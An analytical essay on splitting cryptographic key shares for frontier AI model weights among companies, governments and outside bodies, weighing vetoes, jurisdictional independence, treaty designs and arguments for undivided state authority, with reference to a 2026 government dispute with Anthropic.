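Suppose a company, its government and an outside body each hold one share of the key to a model's weights. Under a 2-of-3 rule, none of them can decrypt the weights alone. But if the government can order the company to use its share, the government controls two shares and can decrypt the weights without the outside body's agreement.

In general, an authority that commands k of the n shares in a t-of-n scheme can decrypt alone if k is at least t. It can block everyone else if k is at least n − t + 1. For three holders this gives:

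| Whom the government can command | Under 2-of-3 | Under 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the others | Needs one of them to decrypt; cannot block alone | Needs both to decrypt; can block alone |
| The company | Can decrypt and block alone | Needs the outside body to decrypt; can block alone |
| The company and the outside body | Can decrypt and block alone | Can decrypt and block alone |

A 3-of-3 rule restores the outside body's influence by giving every holder a veto, including over lawful transfers. If the government asks for a transfer and each of the other two holders wrongly refuses one proper request in twenty, about one in ten proper requests will fail. A company might also withhold its share to negotiate a better price, or an outside body might be unable to decide.

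The veto is worth this drawback only if the outside body can really refuse. Suppose an improper demand has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding against the company. A domestic charity that answers to the same courts and officials might give in nine times out of ten once the company has, so the demand would still succeed 27 per cent of the time. Adding a second such charity would lower that only to about 24 per cent. If the outside body were instead abroad and gave in one time in twenty, the demand would succeed 1.5 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the foreign holder would be the better choice under any plausible ones.

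Designers have to measure the key-holders' independence by the number of separate jurisdictions and chains of command they are under, rather than by the number of people. For each holder, the designers should ask who can dismiss her, prosecute her, cut off her funding or stop her at the border. If the answers are the same for two holders, the pair offers little more protection than one holder would. A key share in the company's London office adds little if headquarters in California can order the office to send it back.

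Even a well-chosen outside body protects only the encrypted copy. The company normally keeps its original weights in usable form, so a government that can command the company can ignore the quorum and demand a fresh copy. The company could prevent this only by placing its own working copy under the same quorum, and few companies would let outsiders switch off their main product. Joint custody is therefore more useful against a foreign recipient than against the company's home government. At Los Alamos, the company and the laboratory were both under American law, so adding key-holders from either would not have restrained the US government.

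A compulsory delay could help where adding another key-holder would not. The holders might agree that two weeks must pass between a request and the decryption, so that anyone who objects can go to court. On 9 March, Anthropic sued over its designation, and it won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, on 26 March, so two weeks might be too short unless a court first issued a temporary order. The delay also fails if officials can forbid the holders from telling anyone about the request.

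### Shares in several states

Dividing key shares among holders in several countries can keep one government from commanding a quorum. Suppose an American company, the American government, and public agencies in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands each hold one share under a 3-of-5 rule. If the three foreign agencies are independent of Washington, it commands at most two shares and can neither decrypt the weights nor block decryption alone. But the three agencies could together decrypt an American model against Washington's wishes, which no American government is likely to accept.

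The United States could insist on holding a separate part of the key, so that the weights could not be unlocked without it. Other members might then demand the same, and the scheme would soon require unanimity. One compromise is to give a veto only to the state where the model was developed, although the other members would then be in a system that could exclude them but not the United States.

The effect of a deadlock depends on whether the model is already running. Before a transfer, the weights stay encrypted where they are, so a deadlock mainly causes delay. If a running model needs its permission renewed regularly, a deadlock switches it off, which could be disastrous if it is defending a power grid. The parties can reverse this default so that permission continues unless a quorum votes to end it. That favours whoever has the model, so it suits a recipient the others already trust.

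If the rule lets one member declare an emergency and then act alone, that member will be tempted to declare one unnecessarily. A safer exception would allow emergency use of a model but not the release of its weights. For example, the holders could approve in advance a sealed machine that answers questions for 72 hours, after which a quorum must agree to continue. The holders can end this kind of use if they made a mistake.

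A member that withdraws takes its share with it, but the remaining holders can make that share useless by refreshing their own. Under a 3-of-5 scheme, the remaining members can still open the model after two departures, but only if all three agree. If three members withdraw together, the remaining two can no longer open the model, while the three who left can if they have a copy of the encrypted file. The treaty should therefore specify where that file may be stored and require the remaining members to refresh their shares after the first departure, without waiting for a second.

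### Proposals to divide control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that several parties could share control over the computing power for risky training, so that the training would not proceed without their consent. This would still constrain a government that seized the company's original file of the weights, because it would need chips to train a successor. It would be less effective against someone who only wants to run the stolen model. The paper also warned that badly designed controls on computing could concentrate power.

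*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the British research organisation Forethought, makes perhaps the strongest argument for restraining officials. It points out that leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and that these people sometimes refuse. Advanced AI systems could replace many of them, so a president or company head with sole control of such systems might stage a coup with very little help. The report recommends that no small group have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and that developers design their models not to assist in a coup.

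Key-holders may matter more as AI replaces other staff, because they would be among the few people an official still had to persuade. The greatest danger may also come from people with lawful authority, whom ordinary security measures treat as trusted.

Forethought has also proposed an international body modelled on Intelsat, founded in 1964, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The United States led it and at first held a majority of the votes, while its partners got a share in the technology and some say over it. This model is more realistic than one with equal votes, since a country with a large lead has little reason to give up all of it.

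For custody, the voting threshold matters more than the number of members. If the leading state has 60 of 100 votes and releasing a key takes a simple majority, the other members cannot stop the release. At a threshold of 75, the leader needs 15 more votes from other members. Those members have 40 votes between them, so they still cannot release the key without the leader. Both sides could plausibly accept this arrangement because neither can release the key alone.

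### The case for undivided authority

Supporters of undivided state control can appeal to democracy, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company or the members of a foreign agency. Hegseth told Congress that the head of Anthropic should not have "a sole decision-making over what we do", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. After the September ruling, Michael welcomed the fact that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Both were parties to the dispute, but the principle doesn't depend on their motives. A company that can veto a military operation has private power over a public decision, even when it uses that power well.

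Officials can also argue that a cyberattack may be over before key-holders in four time zones have joined the same call. They can add that commanders cannot plan around a system that a third party may withdraw. The appeals court cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform.

Accountability is perhaps the best argument for letting officials command the key-holders. If one official decides, the public knows whom to blame. If a company, a ministry and an international body share the decision, each can blame the other two. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI companies as a national responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. If the government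 has that responsibility, it can reasonably claim the powers that go with it.

The events of 2026 weaken the accountability argument. The Commerce Department did not publish its order, and the administration kept its model-testing framework secret, so the public could not judge either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision "entirely arbitrary", with no formal tests or agreed thresholds behind it. In October, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, which they said let governments punish "any company that falls out of favor". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that they also complained that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it.

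But secrecy and haste are reasons for better procedure, not necessarily for a foreign veto. Rozenshtein blamed the dispute on Congress, which had set no substantive rules for military AI. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

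A statute could give the state sole authority to decide on a transfer but require key-holders to check that the order followed the law. They would confirm that the right official had signed it, that any required court approval was genuine and that the waiting period had passed. They could not refuse an order only because they disagreed with it. This would stop an official who bypassed the legal process, and the key-holders would be witnesses, but it would not stop a government that followed the process for a harmful purpose.

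It also makes sense for the law to let one authority block a transfer quickly, subject to review, but to require several to approve one. A mistaken order to block a model leaves its users without service for some weeks, as happened in June, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken release of weights.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to treating AI as a weapon whose spread governments must prevent. They argued that such policies concentrate power in a few organisations and create single points of failure, and they preferred to make society more resilient to misuse. Their objection mainly concerns how many models should be under this kind of custody. Someone who agrees with them could still want two people present when a model with dangerous cyber capabilities is transferred.

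Warheads and frontier models also differ in law, because the American government owns its warheads, while a frontier model usually belongs to a company that sells its use to hospitals and banks as well as to the armed forces. A lock that leaves a warhead unusable for a month harms nobody in peacetime, but the June order cut off customers around the world who had nothing to do with the dispute.

The purpose of U.S. nuclear controls also counts against proposals to restrain presidents with split keys. The United States built these controls to protect the president's authority from thieves, allies and American officers. Only the controls on Thor missiles in England were meant to stop the president himself, who could not launch them without British consent. Britain's veto depended on its separate government and chain of command as well as on its key.
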